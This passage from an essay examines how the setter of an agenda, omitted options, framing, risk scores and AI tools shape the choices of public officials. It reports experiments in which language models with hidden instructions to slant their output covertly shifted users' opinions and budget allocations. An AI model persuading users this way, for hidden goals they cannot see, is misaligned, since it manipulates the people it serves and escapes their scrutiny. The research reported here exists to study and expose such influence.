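A single official has no colleagues to form a cycle with, but someone who controls her options can still influence her decision. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a committee or public agency (the "setter") that puts one budget proposal to the voters. If they reject it, spending goes to a default that the law usually fixes, such as zero or last year's budget. The setter can't change this default but knows what the voters want. Each voter has a favourite budget and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. There is only one vote, and no one else can make a proposal, so the voters can't hold out for the budget they prefer.

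Suppose the only voter is an official who wants a budget of 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. The default is 60 and the setter wants 150. The official accepts anything from 60 to 140, because no budget in that range is further from 100 than the default. At exactly 140 she is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that indifferent voters say yes. The setter therefore offers 140 and gets it.

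More generally, if the default d is below 100, the official accepts anything between d and 200 − d. A setter who wants 150 offers 150 or 200 − d, whichever is smaller.

| Default | Official accepts | Setter offers | Distance from the official's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 to 180 | 150 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 to 140 | 140 | 40 |
| 80 | 80 to 120 | 120 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 only | 100 | 0 |

The setter gets more when the default is worse for the official. With a default of 20, the official would accept a budget of up to 180, but the setter asks for only 150 because that is the budget it wants. Romer and Rosenthal mostly assume a setter who wants the largest possible budget, but they show that the solution changes only slightly if the setter has an ideal budget of its own.

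Romer and Rosenthal warned that zero-base budgeting, which makes an agency justify its whole budget afresh, might increase spending on programmes that Congress would never abolish, because the agency could threaten its supporters with a budget of nothing. They also proposed a test in Oregon, where a school district's default budget was based on its 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year. If the model is right, districts with a low 1916 base should spend more today than otherwise similar districts with a high base. If setters had no special power, the default should make no difference.

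Suppose a tool's explanation of the choice between 140 and 60 is that the office would have to close its evening counter at 60 but could keep it open at 140. Both statements could be true, but the explanation would leave out that a budget of 100 might also keep the counter open. The setter doesn't need bad motives. Romer and Rosenthal's typical setter is someone like a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that more school spending is good for the community.

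### What a right to amend changes

If the official can change the figure before she decides, she will replace whatever the setter proposes with 100, her favourite budget, and then choose it over the default of 60. The setter expects this but still makes a proposal, because 100 is closer to 150 than 60 is. The right to amend also makes any default below 100 irrelevant, since the setter can no longer use it as a threat.

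If the default is 120, though, the right to amend doesn't help the official. She would like to cut the budget to 100, but the setter prefers 120 and can keep it by proposing nothing, which leaves the official with nothing to amend. Political scientists call this gatekeeping. To get 100, the official needs the right to make her own proposal.

The right to amend is also less decisive in a group. The three officials with cycling preferences could amend A to C, C to B, and B back to A for as long as the rules allowed. Someone then has to decide when amendments stop, and that person again influences the outcome. Legislatures sometimes ban amendments altogether, under a closed rule. Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, ran experimental committees with and without a closed rule. The core is the set of outcomes that no group with the power to overturn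 them would want to overturn, and it predicted the committees' choices fairly well in all cases. This gives some support to the idea that procedural rights, as well as preferences, affect what a committee chooses.

A rival proposer could help an official who can't amend proposals. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition between setters would lead to the median voter's budget or leave them some monopoly power. In the example, the result depends on what the rival wants. If the rival wants 50, each setter has a reason to offer a budget closer to 100 than the other's last offer, until both offer 100. But if both want 150 and care only about the final budget, neither gains by offering less than 140. So a second AI tool may not help much if the same people configured it for the same purpose.

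Better information helps the official less than one might expect. Suppose she wrongly believes that the default is 20. She would accept 150, and learning that it is really 60 would make her reject 150 and force the setter down to 140. But learning that 100 is feasible gains her nothing if she can only say yes or no. If she does have a right to amend, she has to think of 100 before she can propose it, and it isn't obvious that she would. (Psychologists have studied a similar problem with fault trees, diagrams that list the possible causes of a failure, by leaving causes out.)

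What the setter knows about the official may matter just as much. If the setter thinks her limit is equally likely to be 120 or 140, offering 140 risks a rejection that leaves the budget at 60. Offering 120 is safe, and a setter who wants 150 does better on average by offering it. So the official benefits from keeping her limit private. Lupia (1994) examined a different gap in knowledge, using a model of direct legislation with incomplete information in which the only agenda setter is completely informed. Lupia tested the theory by combining surveys with laboratory experiments.

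### One official and one AI system

McKelvey's theorem and the voting cycle mostly don't apply to a single official. If she ranks A above B and B above C, she will choose A whatever order she sees them in. Her choices could still cycle if she, or a tool advising her, compares options two at a time and picks whichever is better on most criteria. If the three policies' rankings on speed, hardship and accuracy match the three officials' rankings, the last option to enter the comparison wins, as it did in the committee. She would at least see the cycle if she looked at all three options together.

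Romer and Rosenthal's model fits her better, but only if she must either accept the recommendation or let the default happen. That is plausible for a caseworker with a long queue and a screen that takes only listed answers, but less so for a minister who can ask for another memo. Any official who can easily type in her own option has something close to a right to amend.

Romer and Rosenthal's model may understate an operator's power because its setter has to take the default as given. An operator might choose the default, for example by configuring the tool to suspend a claim automatically if nobody acts within ten days. In the budget example, a setter who could choose the default would set it at 50 or lower and always get 150. The assumption that the setter knows what the official wants may also fit an AI tool better than a town, because the tool's logs could record every recommendation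 she accepted or rejected.

The assumption that the setter has a purpose is harder to justify. The offer of 140 comes from a setter who wants 150 and works out how much the official will tolerate. A list copied from an old form might leave out 100 by accident, but then there would be no reason to expect 140 as the alternative rather than 90 or 110. So the model estimates how far someone can steer a choice on purpose, and it is little help with options that nobody selected with a result in mind.

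The official in the model also knows exactly how good each option is for her, so she never accepts more than 140. A real official may rely on the tool's description of what a budget of 60 would mean. If that description is accurate but emphasizes the hardship, she might judge 60 to be worse than she otherwise would, and accept 145.

Finally, the model covers one vote, while an official might use the same tool for years. Repetition could help either side. Part of Romer and Rosenthal's follow-up article, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), examines how a setter can exploit a sequence of elections. But the official is no better off with 140 than with 60, so she loses nothing by refusing. If the setter has to make another proposal next year, refusing might get her a better offer.

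## Do people notice missing options and slanted framing?

An official with the right to amend a proposal still has to think of an amendment, such as setting a budget of 100 or correcting a payroll record. To study how well people fill such gaps, psychologists have removed items from a list and checked whether people compensated for the missing ones.

### A car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used a fault tree of possible reasons why a car fails to start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". College students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and divided the delays among the branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results in detail.

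Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Deleting a branch doesn't make cars any less likely to fail for that reason, so students who saw a pruned tree should have counted those failures under "all other problems".

Students mostly didn't notice the missing branches. Those who saw the full tree attributed 39.0% of failures to starting, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to other problems. With those three branches removed, "other" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose to only 14.0%. Students assigned the rest to the branches still shown, so the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

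| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | What it should have been | Part of the missing share that reached "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

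The last column shows the actual rise in "other" divided by the rise needed to account for the missing branches. The needed rise is based on the answers of people who saw the full tree, not on garage records, so the groups only had to agree with each other, and nobody had to know why cars really fail.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the deletions as lay people, but they did a little better than that suggests. They moved 41% of the missing share, while students with the same tree moved 16%. Some of that gap may be chance, since only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one. The mechanics' estimates still left out most of what the diagram omitted.

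The instructions also told the students that the listed categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", and the "other" branch was there to catch whatever the list left out. A second study replicated the findings. People given pruned trees also judged that cars fail to start less often overall, so an incomplete list can make the whole problem seem less common.

Several things could explain this. People may struggle to think of causes they cannot see (availability bias). They may be unsure where a cause belongs, and file a starter-motor fault under "battery" when its own branch is gone. Or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the main causes, which would make a low figure for "other" a reasonable inference from a misleading source. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested these explanations by varying the credibility of the cover story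 and by separately observing how people generated causes and how they sorted them. They identify availability bias as a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and found that ambiguity about where causes belong adds to the problem in some cases.

Trust may matter more in a government office than in a laboratory, since a caseworker has some reason to think that her own agency's software covers the usual possibilities. This is an inference. Applying results about causes to options is also an inference, because the students were estimating how often things go wrong and were not asked what to do about it.

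But the two are linked, because an explanation that omits a cause can make an option look worse. Suppose the tool in the benefits office lists reasons why a payroll record might show too much income, such as an undeclared job or extra hours, but leaves out a mix-up between two people. A caseworker who would otherwise put the chance of a wrong record at 30% might now put it at 15%. On the made-up figures used earlier, suspending the claim would then do 1.5 units of expected harm and correcting the record would do 2, so she would suspend the claim even if "correct the record" were on her screen.

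### Two hundred saved, four hundred dead

In the best-known experiment on framing, the options stay the same and only their descriptions change. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% preferred to save 200 for certain.

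Another group of 155 read about the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group 78% took the gamble, so two accurate descriptions of the same programmes produced opposite majorities.

Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in 36 samples as part of the Many Labs project and found a shift in the same direction, but roughly half as large as the original. That is still a large effect for a change of wording, but it doesn't justify assuming that a relabelled button will usually reverse a majority.

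Each original student saw only one version, so none could notice the slant by comparing the two. An official who reads "200 will be saved" on a screen is in the same position. She could work out the other version by subtraction, but she would have to think to do it, much as the mechanics would have had to think of the ignition.

The wording of a question can distort estimates as well as choices. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment by Fischhoff and MacGregor in which four groups judged how deadly various conditions are, each answering a different question. The researchers converted every answer to deaths per 100,000 people afflicted, so all four groups were in effect estimating the same number for each condition.

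| Question about heart attacks | Deaths per 100,000 implied by the answers |
|---|---|
| Of every 100,000 people afflicted, how many die? | 13,011 |
| Given a number of people afflicted, how many died? | 3,666 |
| For each person who dies, how many survive? | 131 |
| Given a number of deaths, how many people survived? | 27,477 |
| *Actual figure* | *16,250* |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of about 210, although both came from people who were thinking about survivors. The answers for influenza ranged from 6 to 511, while the actual figure was 1. People answering such questions probably have no firm number in mind, so the form of the question strongly affects their answers. An official may know her own values better than she knows the death rate from influenza, but a tool that asks her for an estimate could influence her in this way before it recommends anything.

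### A score that makes risk count for more

Courts and other public bodies use risk assessments, tools that predict how likely a bad outcome is, such as a defendant missing a trial. A risk score can change, as intended, how risky an official thinks someone is. It can also change how much weight she gives to risk compared with, say, the defendant's liberty. This second effect is a form of framing, because risk stands out when it has a number next to it.

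These effects are hard to separate because both change the decision. Green and Chen (2020) separated them in an online experiment with 2,140 lay participants in the United States, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. About half of the participants considered defendants awaiting trial, and the rest considered applications for government home improvement loans. In each setting, some participants saw a score between 0% and 100% without any recommendation, and others saw no score.

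About three-quarters of the participants made decisions and the others estimated risks. Asking the decision-makers for their own estimates would have drawn their attention to risk, so Green and Chen used the average of the others' estimates as a proxy. They could then compare decisions made with and without the score at the same level of perceived risk.

In the loans setting, the score made people more cautious. When people perceived an applicant's risk as 30%, the chance that they would reject the applicant was 18.8% if they had seen a score and 8.7% if they had not. People who saw the score also made more accurate predictions, and their average estimate of the risk was 24.3% instead of 38.5%, which should have led to more loans. In Green and Chen's simulations, the rejection rate would have dropped from 22.2% to 14.9% if the score had changed only the predictions. The rate ended at 23.2%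 because the score also changed how people weighed risk.

The pretrial results were more mixed. At a perceived risk of 30%, the score made detention 6.3 percentage points less likely, and at 60% it made detention 8.7 points more likely. Participants who saw the score detained slightly fewer people overall, but the simulations suggest that the new weighting widened the gap in detention rates between Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

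Participants did not seem to notice any of this. Those who saw a score gave risk more weight in their decisions but expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. They had also read a tutorial explaining the other considerations and answered questions to show they understood it. So a general reminder that other things matter did not prevent the shift toward risk. Green and Chen did not test a specific warning about the score.

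It is unclear whether officials would do better. Green and Chen cite an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to incarcerate a defendant of low socioeconomic status and less likely to incarcerate one of high status. The experiment shows that judges respond to scores, but not whether the scores changed their beliefs about the defendant or the weight they gave to risk. Green and Chen also cite research on financial professionals, in which greater experience did not protect people from being primed to think about risk. This research is suggestive, but it did not test caseworkers.

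The experiment also gave participants only two options, release or detain. Green and Chen note that real courts often release people on conditions such as a cash bond or electronic monitoring. A cautious participant might have chosen one of those instead of detention, so the effects could be different with more options.

### Assistants with a point of view

A risk score draws attention to one number, and a language model can do something similar with whole sentences, adapted to whatever the user writes. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a short online post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions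 to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

Participants could ignore the suggestions, but the assistant's side of the argument still affected what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Jakesch and colleagues call this latent persuasion and contrast it with ordinary choice architecture, such as the order of items in a menu, which users can at least see. A model's preference for one opinion may be invisible to its users and even to the people who built the system.

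The researchers deliberately chose a strong slant, and it took some effort to maintain. The model tended to follow writers who argued firmly for one side, so the researchers had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An operator who wanted to steer officials might have to do the same. A model without such instructions might pose a different problem by reinforcing what the official already thinks.

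In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) used a task closer to government. They recruited 299 Americans online, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats, and asked each to act as a mayor dividing leftover funds among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Participants proposed a budget, discussed it with a language model, and then submitted a final budget. The researchers had assigned each person a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them.

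Both parties moved towards the model's side, even when it was not their own. The figures below are average percentage-point changes in each area's share of the budget.

| Group | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

In each case, more than 8 points of the budget moved from one side to the other after a short conversation, typically about five exchanges. The Republicans' cut to veterans' services is the only change in the table that could easily be due to chance. Many participants (48%) invited the influence by asking the model for its opinion on the budget.

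Fisher and colleagues then compared the persuasion techniques of the slanted and neutral models, such as repetition or appeals to authority, and found no significant difference. The models did differ in framing. For example, the conservative model talked more about security and defence than the neutral one. A reviewer who searched these conversations for manipulative techniques would have found little difference between the models.

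The neutral model may not have been neutral either. In a separate task, the same participants gave their opinions on little-known political topics before and after asking a model about them. On topics that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing, the neutral model moved participants from both parties in a liberal direction, and the liberal model had no further effect. Fisher and colleagues suggest that opinions on such topics may depend on which aspect is most salient. If so, any description short enough to read will probably favour some side, and an agency cannot assume that an assistant without special instructions is an unbiased baseline.

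Noticing the slant did not seem to help. Of the participants with a slanted model, 54% said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased, and the researchers found no significant difference between their shifts and those of other participants. Only about a hundred people noticed the bias, which may be too few to detect a modest benefit, and noticing a bias is different from being told about it in advance. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people were less affected in some comparisons, but this knowledge was not randomly assigned, so other differences between participants may explain the result.

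Developers have since replaced GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 several times, so these experiments are better evidence of how readers respond to a slant than of how persuasive a current system would be.

### Could anyone add an option?

In the experiments with risk scores and the mayor's budget, the researchers set the options. A participant who thought the city should spend the money on roads, or save it, could not say so in the final budget. The results show how presentation affects people's choices among the listed options, but not whether people would notice if an AI system left an option off the list.

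A more direct test would have an AI system draft options for real caseworkers and omit a procedure that is in their own manual. Some caseworkers would get a blank line for adding another option, and the researcher would count how many used it. The fault-tree results suggest that the blank line would help only partly, since the "all other problems" category served a similar purpose. But people may search harder for an action they need than for a cause they are asked to put a percentage on.

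The choice of participants in such a test would matter as much as the design. Apart from the 340 judges, nobody in the experiments described here took part as a public official. Mechanics know cars, but they have no rule for which causes to consider. A caseworker, by contrast, may have learned the correction procedure in training and may have a duty to use it.

### Colleagues, rules and time

Outside the laboratory, officials also follow or ignore a tool for reasons that have little to do with what they notice. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that criminal court judges in pretrial hearings invoked risk scores selectively, to justify punitive sanctions, while dealing with heavy caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny. A judge who quotes a score to defend a decision she already favoured has not been steered by it in the way Green and Chen's participants were, but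 the score may still affect which decisions she can easily defend.

Other officials do seem to move towards their tools' assessments. Chouldechova and colleagues (2022) studied workers who screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline, and found that their decisions became better aligned with the tool's assessments after the agency introduced it. They also examined whether workers were more likely to override the tool when a glitch had produced wrong risk scores. Green and Chen cite evidence that experts can override some erroneous predictions in practice. But a worker can see a wrong score and may notice that it conflicts with the rest of the file, whereas a missing option leaves nothing on the screen to question.

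Participants in the AI experiments also worked alone. In an office, a colleague who has handled a similar case could mention the correction procedure, and that might help more than any warning label. But colleagues who use the same screen may not know about the procedure either, and in the committee experiments described earlier, the agenda still had a large influence when members could talk freely.

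With long use, people could get better or worse at noticing missing options. Green and Chen's participants finished in about 19 minutes, and Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects. A caseworker who uses a tool for years might learn from successful appeals that payroll records are often wrong, or she might get so used to two buttons that she stops looking for a third. Claimants can also object. The claimant who shares a name with another worker has every reason to point out that the record is wrong, if the office gives him a chance before it stops his payments.

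## What do developers settle before anyone asks for an explanation?

The claimant with the common name can object only after the tool has flagged his claim. By then, somebody has decided to use a model and chosen what it predicts, which facts go into it, which outputs a caseworker sees and how the tool explains them. Each of these choices limits what a later explanation can include.

### Whether to build anything

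*AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a training workbook for civil servants, places agenda-setting power at the start of a project, when a team judges whether a model is the right approach. That judgment depends on the team's data and resources, its existing processes, and the problem itself. The benefits office might have spent the same money on getting employers to file correct payroll records. Once it has a tool that scores claims, the explanations cover why the tool singled out one claim rather than another, but not why the office chose to score claims rather than fix the records.

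In their workbook, Leslie and colleagues define agenda-setting power as one actor's power to set the agenda that another must follow, limiting the other to behaviour that the first considers acceptable, tolerable or desired. The definition fits an operator who deletes an option on purpose better than a developer who copied two labels from an old form and has no opinion about corrections. Leslie and colleagues also claim that people who control resources too often hoard this power, but they give no figures.

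### How a good lead became a credit score above 500

Problem formulation means turning a practical aim into a target that a model can predict. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the example of an employer who wants "good" sales staff. No database records who is good, so the employer might predict sales figures instead. An explanation of the tool's ranking can then include whatever predicts sales, but not that a rejected applicant would have been kinder to customers.

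One of the two authors worked for six months as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people who needed a loan but had poor credit or little credit history. CarCorp wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

The staff first agreed that a good lead for a dealer was someone that dealer would finance, so the task was to match people with dealers. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. The company had approximate credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, and market research suggested that dealers were much more likely to finance someone with a score above 500. So the team tried to predict which leads scored above 500. Many of the known scores fell between 476 and 525, and the models classified these people little better than chance.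 The company eventually halted the project.

Someone with a score of 480 might have reached the one dealer willing to lend to her under the first formulation, but no dealer under the second, even if dealers had financed similar people before. The explanations would have differed too, though this is an inference because the tool never went into use. An explanation from a matching tool could include the fact that a certain dealer had approved people like her. An explanation from a tool that predicts credit scores could be based only on signs of a low score, because the predicted score doesn't depend on the dealer.

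Matching would have repeated the dealers' past preferences, including their biases, while the credit-score version might have led dealers to consider people they usually passed over, so Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching was fairer. But nobody at CarCorp explicitly debated the ethics of the choice, which depended heavily on the available data and the cost of buying more. Passi and Barocas studied one private company, although they saw similar dynamics in several of its other projects. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) describes problem formulation in general as ad hoc, informal and driven by intuition.

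Even a technical detail of what a tool predicts can matter. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) cites research by Black and colleagues on choosing whom to audit for unpaid tax. A tax office can predict how many dollars someone has misreported or whether the amount exceeds some threshold, and the choice greatly affects who gets audited. Suppose one taxpayer has a 10% chance of having hidden $100,000 and another has an 80% chance of having hidden $5,000. The expected amounts are $10,000 and $4,000, so a tool that predicts dollars selects the first taxpayer. A tool that predicts who has hidden more than $1,000 selects the second. A truthful explanation of either selection could leave out that the other target would have selected someone else.

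### Facts that the model never sees

The choice of inputs limits explanations more directly. Leslie and colleagues mention a medical diagnosis model that leaves out measures of deprivation. An explanation based on that model's inputs cannot include poverty, even if poverty helped make the patient ill. Likewise, if the benefits tool has no field for "another worker has the same name", its explanation cannot include that fact.

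The law sometimes keeps developers from using an input. CarCorp could not get exact credit scores from the credit bureaus because the US Fair Credit Reporting Act required each person's explicit consent, and people had no reason to give that consent to a company that made no lending decisions.

A predictive model relies on differences between people, so a cause that affects everyone equally is harder to capture, however important it is. *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017) reports Prins and Reich's argument that if nearly everyone who enters the criminal justice system has lived under some social condition, that condition will not predict which of them the police arrest again. Garfinkel made much the same complaint about doctors who compared rioters' brains and ignored the housing that the rioters had in common. Adding a field for the condition would help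 only if the developer also found data from a time or place where the condition was different.

### What the screen allows

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) describes several ways software affects people's options. It can remove an option, as when a platform blocks someone from sharing copyrighted material. It can make an option harder to use, or attach an automatic penalty, such as disabling a leased car after a missed payment. It can also create options, for example by showing someone a job advertisement she would not have found.

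Lazar also counts creating options as a kind of power. A developer who adds a "correct the record" button influences the caseworker's choice, just as one who leaves it out does. So the objection to the two-button screen has to be that the design excludes something better or that the wrong person chose the design, not simply that somebody designed it.

Software also makes such decisions reach further. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a tool sold by the company Northpointe that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. People could once influence bail decisions across several American jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. The head of Northpointe can now do so by, for example, choosing one definition of fairness over another. By the same reasoning, a developer who omits the correction procedure affects every office that uses the software, whereas a caseworker who forgets it affects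 only her own cases.

### Detain, release or send a text message

American judges often have to decide whether to detain a defendant before trial, partly because he might not come back to court. A risk score helps them choose between detaining and releasing him, the only two options in Green and Chen's experiment. Barabas and colleagues think courts should also ask what would lower the risk. A score that treats risk as fixed can help a judge decide whom not to release, but it offers little guidance on that question.

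The facts that predict risk may be of little use for reducing it. Nobody can change a defendant's age or past arrests. Even a fact that someone can change may be only a symptom. In another example from Prins and Reich, intensive policing leads both to more arrests and to more resentment of the police. Resentment then predicts arrest, but reducing resentment would not prevent arrests. Barabas and colleagues would therefore use machine learning to suggest possible causes, and test interventions in randomized trials where feasible. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that good predictions may not lead to good decisions in predictive optimization, their term for one type of algorithmic decision-making.

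Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, tested whether redesigning New York City's summons form would get more people to court. The summonses were for minor offences, such as having an open container of alcohol, and about 40% of people who receive one have historically missed court. The old form gave the court date near the bottom, below details such as the person's height and hair colour, and mentioned arrest warrants only on the back. The researchers and the city moved the date to the top and the warrant warning to the front. Police officers switched forms at different times, so the researchers could compare the last people to get the old form from each officer with the first to get the new one.

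In a second study, they randomly assigned 23,243 people who had given the police a phone number to get either no messages or three texts in the week before court. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, later ran a randomized trial with 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California.

| Trial | Outcome | Without the change | With the change |
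|---|---|---|---|
| New York, new form | Missed court | 47% | 40.8% |
| New York, text messages | Missed court | 37.9% | 29.9% |
| Santa Clara, text messages | Warrant for missing court | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| Santa Clara, text messages | Incarceration for missing court | 6.2% | 4.8% |

In New York, messages that mentioned the warrant reduced missed court dates by 9 to 10 percentage points, while messages that only helped people plan reduced them by 6. Fishbane and colleagues infer that many people miss court because they don't know what will happen if they do. According to the University of Chicago's *Crime Lab finds behavioral nudges improve court attendance in NYC*, the courts now send the most effective messages to everyone who gives a phone number on the summons.

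These trials don't show that a judge could replace detention with text messages. The New York defendants faced charges so minor that they typically would not have been detained anyway. Only about 11% of them gave a phone number, and those people were slightly more likely to attend court even without a reminder. The Santa Clara trial shows that reminders can prevent some jail time, but that was jail for missing court, not detention before trial. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also describe earlier evidence on reminders as mixed. Reminders also don't help a judge who fears that a defendant will commit another crime.

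Even so, a reminder could change a close decision. Suppose a judge detains anyone with more than a 35% chance of missing court, and a defendant's chance is 40%. If text reminders cut that by a fifth, as they did in New York, it would fall to 32% and the judge would release him. The decision would then depend on whether he has a working phone, but an explanation tailored to "detain or release" need not mention that. A score based on records from before the court sent reminders would also overstate his risk once it started sending them.

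The old summons form is an example of a shared cause. Because everyone received the same form, a model trained on the city's records could not have learned that the layout mattered. Its explanations might have cited a defendant's age or earlier missed court dates, and might have been accurate about who was likelier to miss court. But nobody reading them would have thought of moving the court date to the top of the page.

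A developer could leave out reminders in good faith. Fishbane and colleagues found that laypeople see missing court as more deliberate than missing a medical appointment, and that this belief makes them less supportive of reminders. Criminal justice professionals were less likely to see it as deliberate. So a developer who has never worked in a court may be more likely to think of punishment than of a text message. A court could still use the same score to decide who gets a phone call or a lift. Barabas and colleagues note that most risk assessments already combine risk with people's needs to inform treatment.

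### Three true explanations of one score

Even after the developer has fixed the score and the buttons, designers still choose which kind of explanation people receive. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) describe several kinds that a tool can give after a decision. It can name the fact that had the most effect, show a similar case, or describe a change that would have led to a different result.

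Suppose the benefits tool scores each claim by adding 10 points for each of the last three months with earnings above the limit, 25 for a recent change of address, and 15 for a missed appointment. It flags any claim with 50 points or more. A claimant who earned above the limit in all three months, recently moved and missed an appointment scores 70.

The average claimant scores 10, with 2 points from earnings, 5 from addresses and 3 from appointments. Claimants whose records show any month of excess earnings average 36, with 28 points from earnings and the same 5 and 3 from addresses and appointments.

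| Fact about the claimant | Points | Points above the average claimant | Points above the average claimant with excess earnings | Total score without this fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months of high earnings | 30 | 28 | 2 | 40 |
| Change of address | 25 | 20 | 20 | 45 |
| Missed appointment | 15 | 12 | 12 | 55 |

If the developer compares him with all claimants, his earnings are the main reason for the high score. If the developer compares him with others who have excess earnings, the main reason is his change of address. Another possible explanation is that the tool would not have flagged him if he had stayed at his old address, since 45 is below the threshold. All three explanations are true. In the first two, the developer chose the contrast class by choosing the comparison group.

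An agency that expects an appeal would prefer an explanation that cites earnings, because a change of address has no legal weight. The claimant would want to know about the 25 points for his move.

Each explanation answers a definite question, so none is arbitrary, and anyone who has the scoring rule can work out all of them. That supports Lima and colleagues' recommendation to prefer models people can understand directly over models that need a separate explanation afterwards. But a caseworker could read the whole scoring rule without learning why the tool flags claims for suspension and never flags records for correction.

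### Who gets the blame?

Lima and colleagues also argue that explanations can shift blame away from designers. People judge others partly by their reasons, so if a system seems to give reasons for a harmful decision, people may blame the system instead of whoever built it. An explanation can also make the person affected seem more in control than he was. A claimant told that moving house made the difference may think about his move and not about the developer who assigned 25 points to moving.

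Officials could absorb blame too, because they are closer to the harm than the designer. A caseworker who signs a suspension after reading the tool's reasons appears to have considered alternatives, even if the screen showed her only one option.

The evidence for this argument is incomplete. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. This shows that people will blame an AI system, but not that explanations make them blame it more. An explanation might also have the opposite effect, because a claimant who learns that he lost 25 points for his address has something specific to challenge and can ask who chose that number.

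### Do buyers and laws limit the developer?

Customers tell developers what to build, laws forbid some inputs, and professional standards require certain checks. All three limit developers' freedom in the cases above, but they don't always constrain the choice that determines the options.

CarCorp began its project because it feared losing its customers, the dealers. But the dealers had little incentive to share their approval decisions, and without those data CarCorp switched from predicting what each dealer would do to predicting credit scores. The dealers therefore influenced the project's purpose but did not choose what it would predict. The law on credit reports limited the company to rough ranges instead of exact scores, but it did not determine what the company had to predict.

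Standards can go further. The workbook by Leslie and colleagues, which expands the UK government's official guidance on AI ethics in the public sector, tells teams to consider whether they need a model and how to define its target. A team that follows this advice has to discuss the choices that nobody at CarCorp debated. The team could still choose badly, and guidance alone gives claimants no way to object.

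Public bodies have the most control when they own the process. New York's courts, police and mayor's office could change the summons form because it was theirs. Health authorities had less control over smartphone apps for tracing COVID-19 contacts. Lazar recounts that these apps could work well only with a Bluetooth system developed by Apple and Google, and that the companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing. He argues that the decision belonged to the health authorities, whether or not the companies struck the right balance.

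An agency that buys a tool falls somewhere between these cases. Its contract could require a third button, or give it the right to change the labels and inspect the scoring rule. Courts do not always seem to have secured a right for defendants to inspect that rule. Barabas and colleagues report that defendants receive their risk scores but typically have no right to see the calculations or the input data, and that critics blame developers' proprietary interests. Their account doesn't show what the courts asked for when they bought the tools. Tender documents and contracts could show whether a vendor refused to provide an option or the agency never requested it, in which case the agency shares responsibility for its absence.

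## What happens when officials and operators write the question?

When an agency uses a general-purpose chatbot, whoever types the prompt decides what to ask and which answers to allow, without waiting for a vendor to add another option. In March 2025 a US government employee used ChatGPT this way to review grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work by historians, museums, archives and others. By early April the government had cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million.

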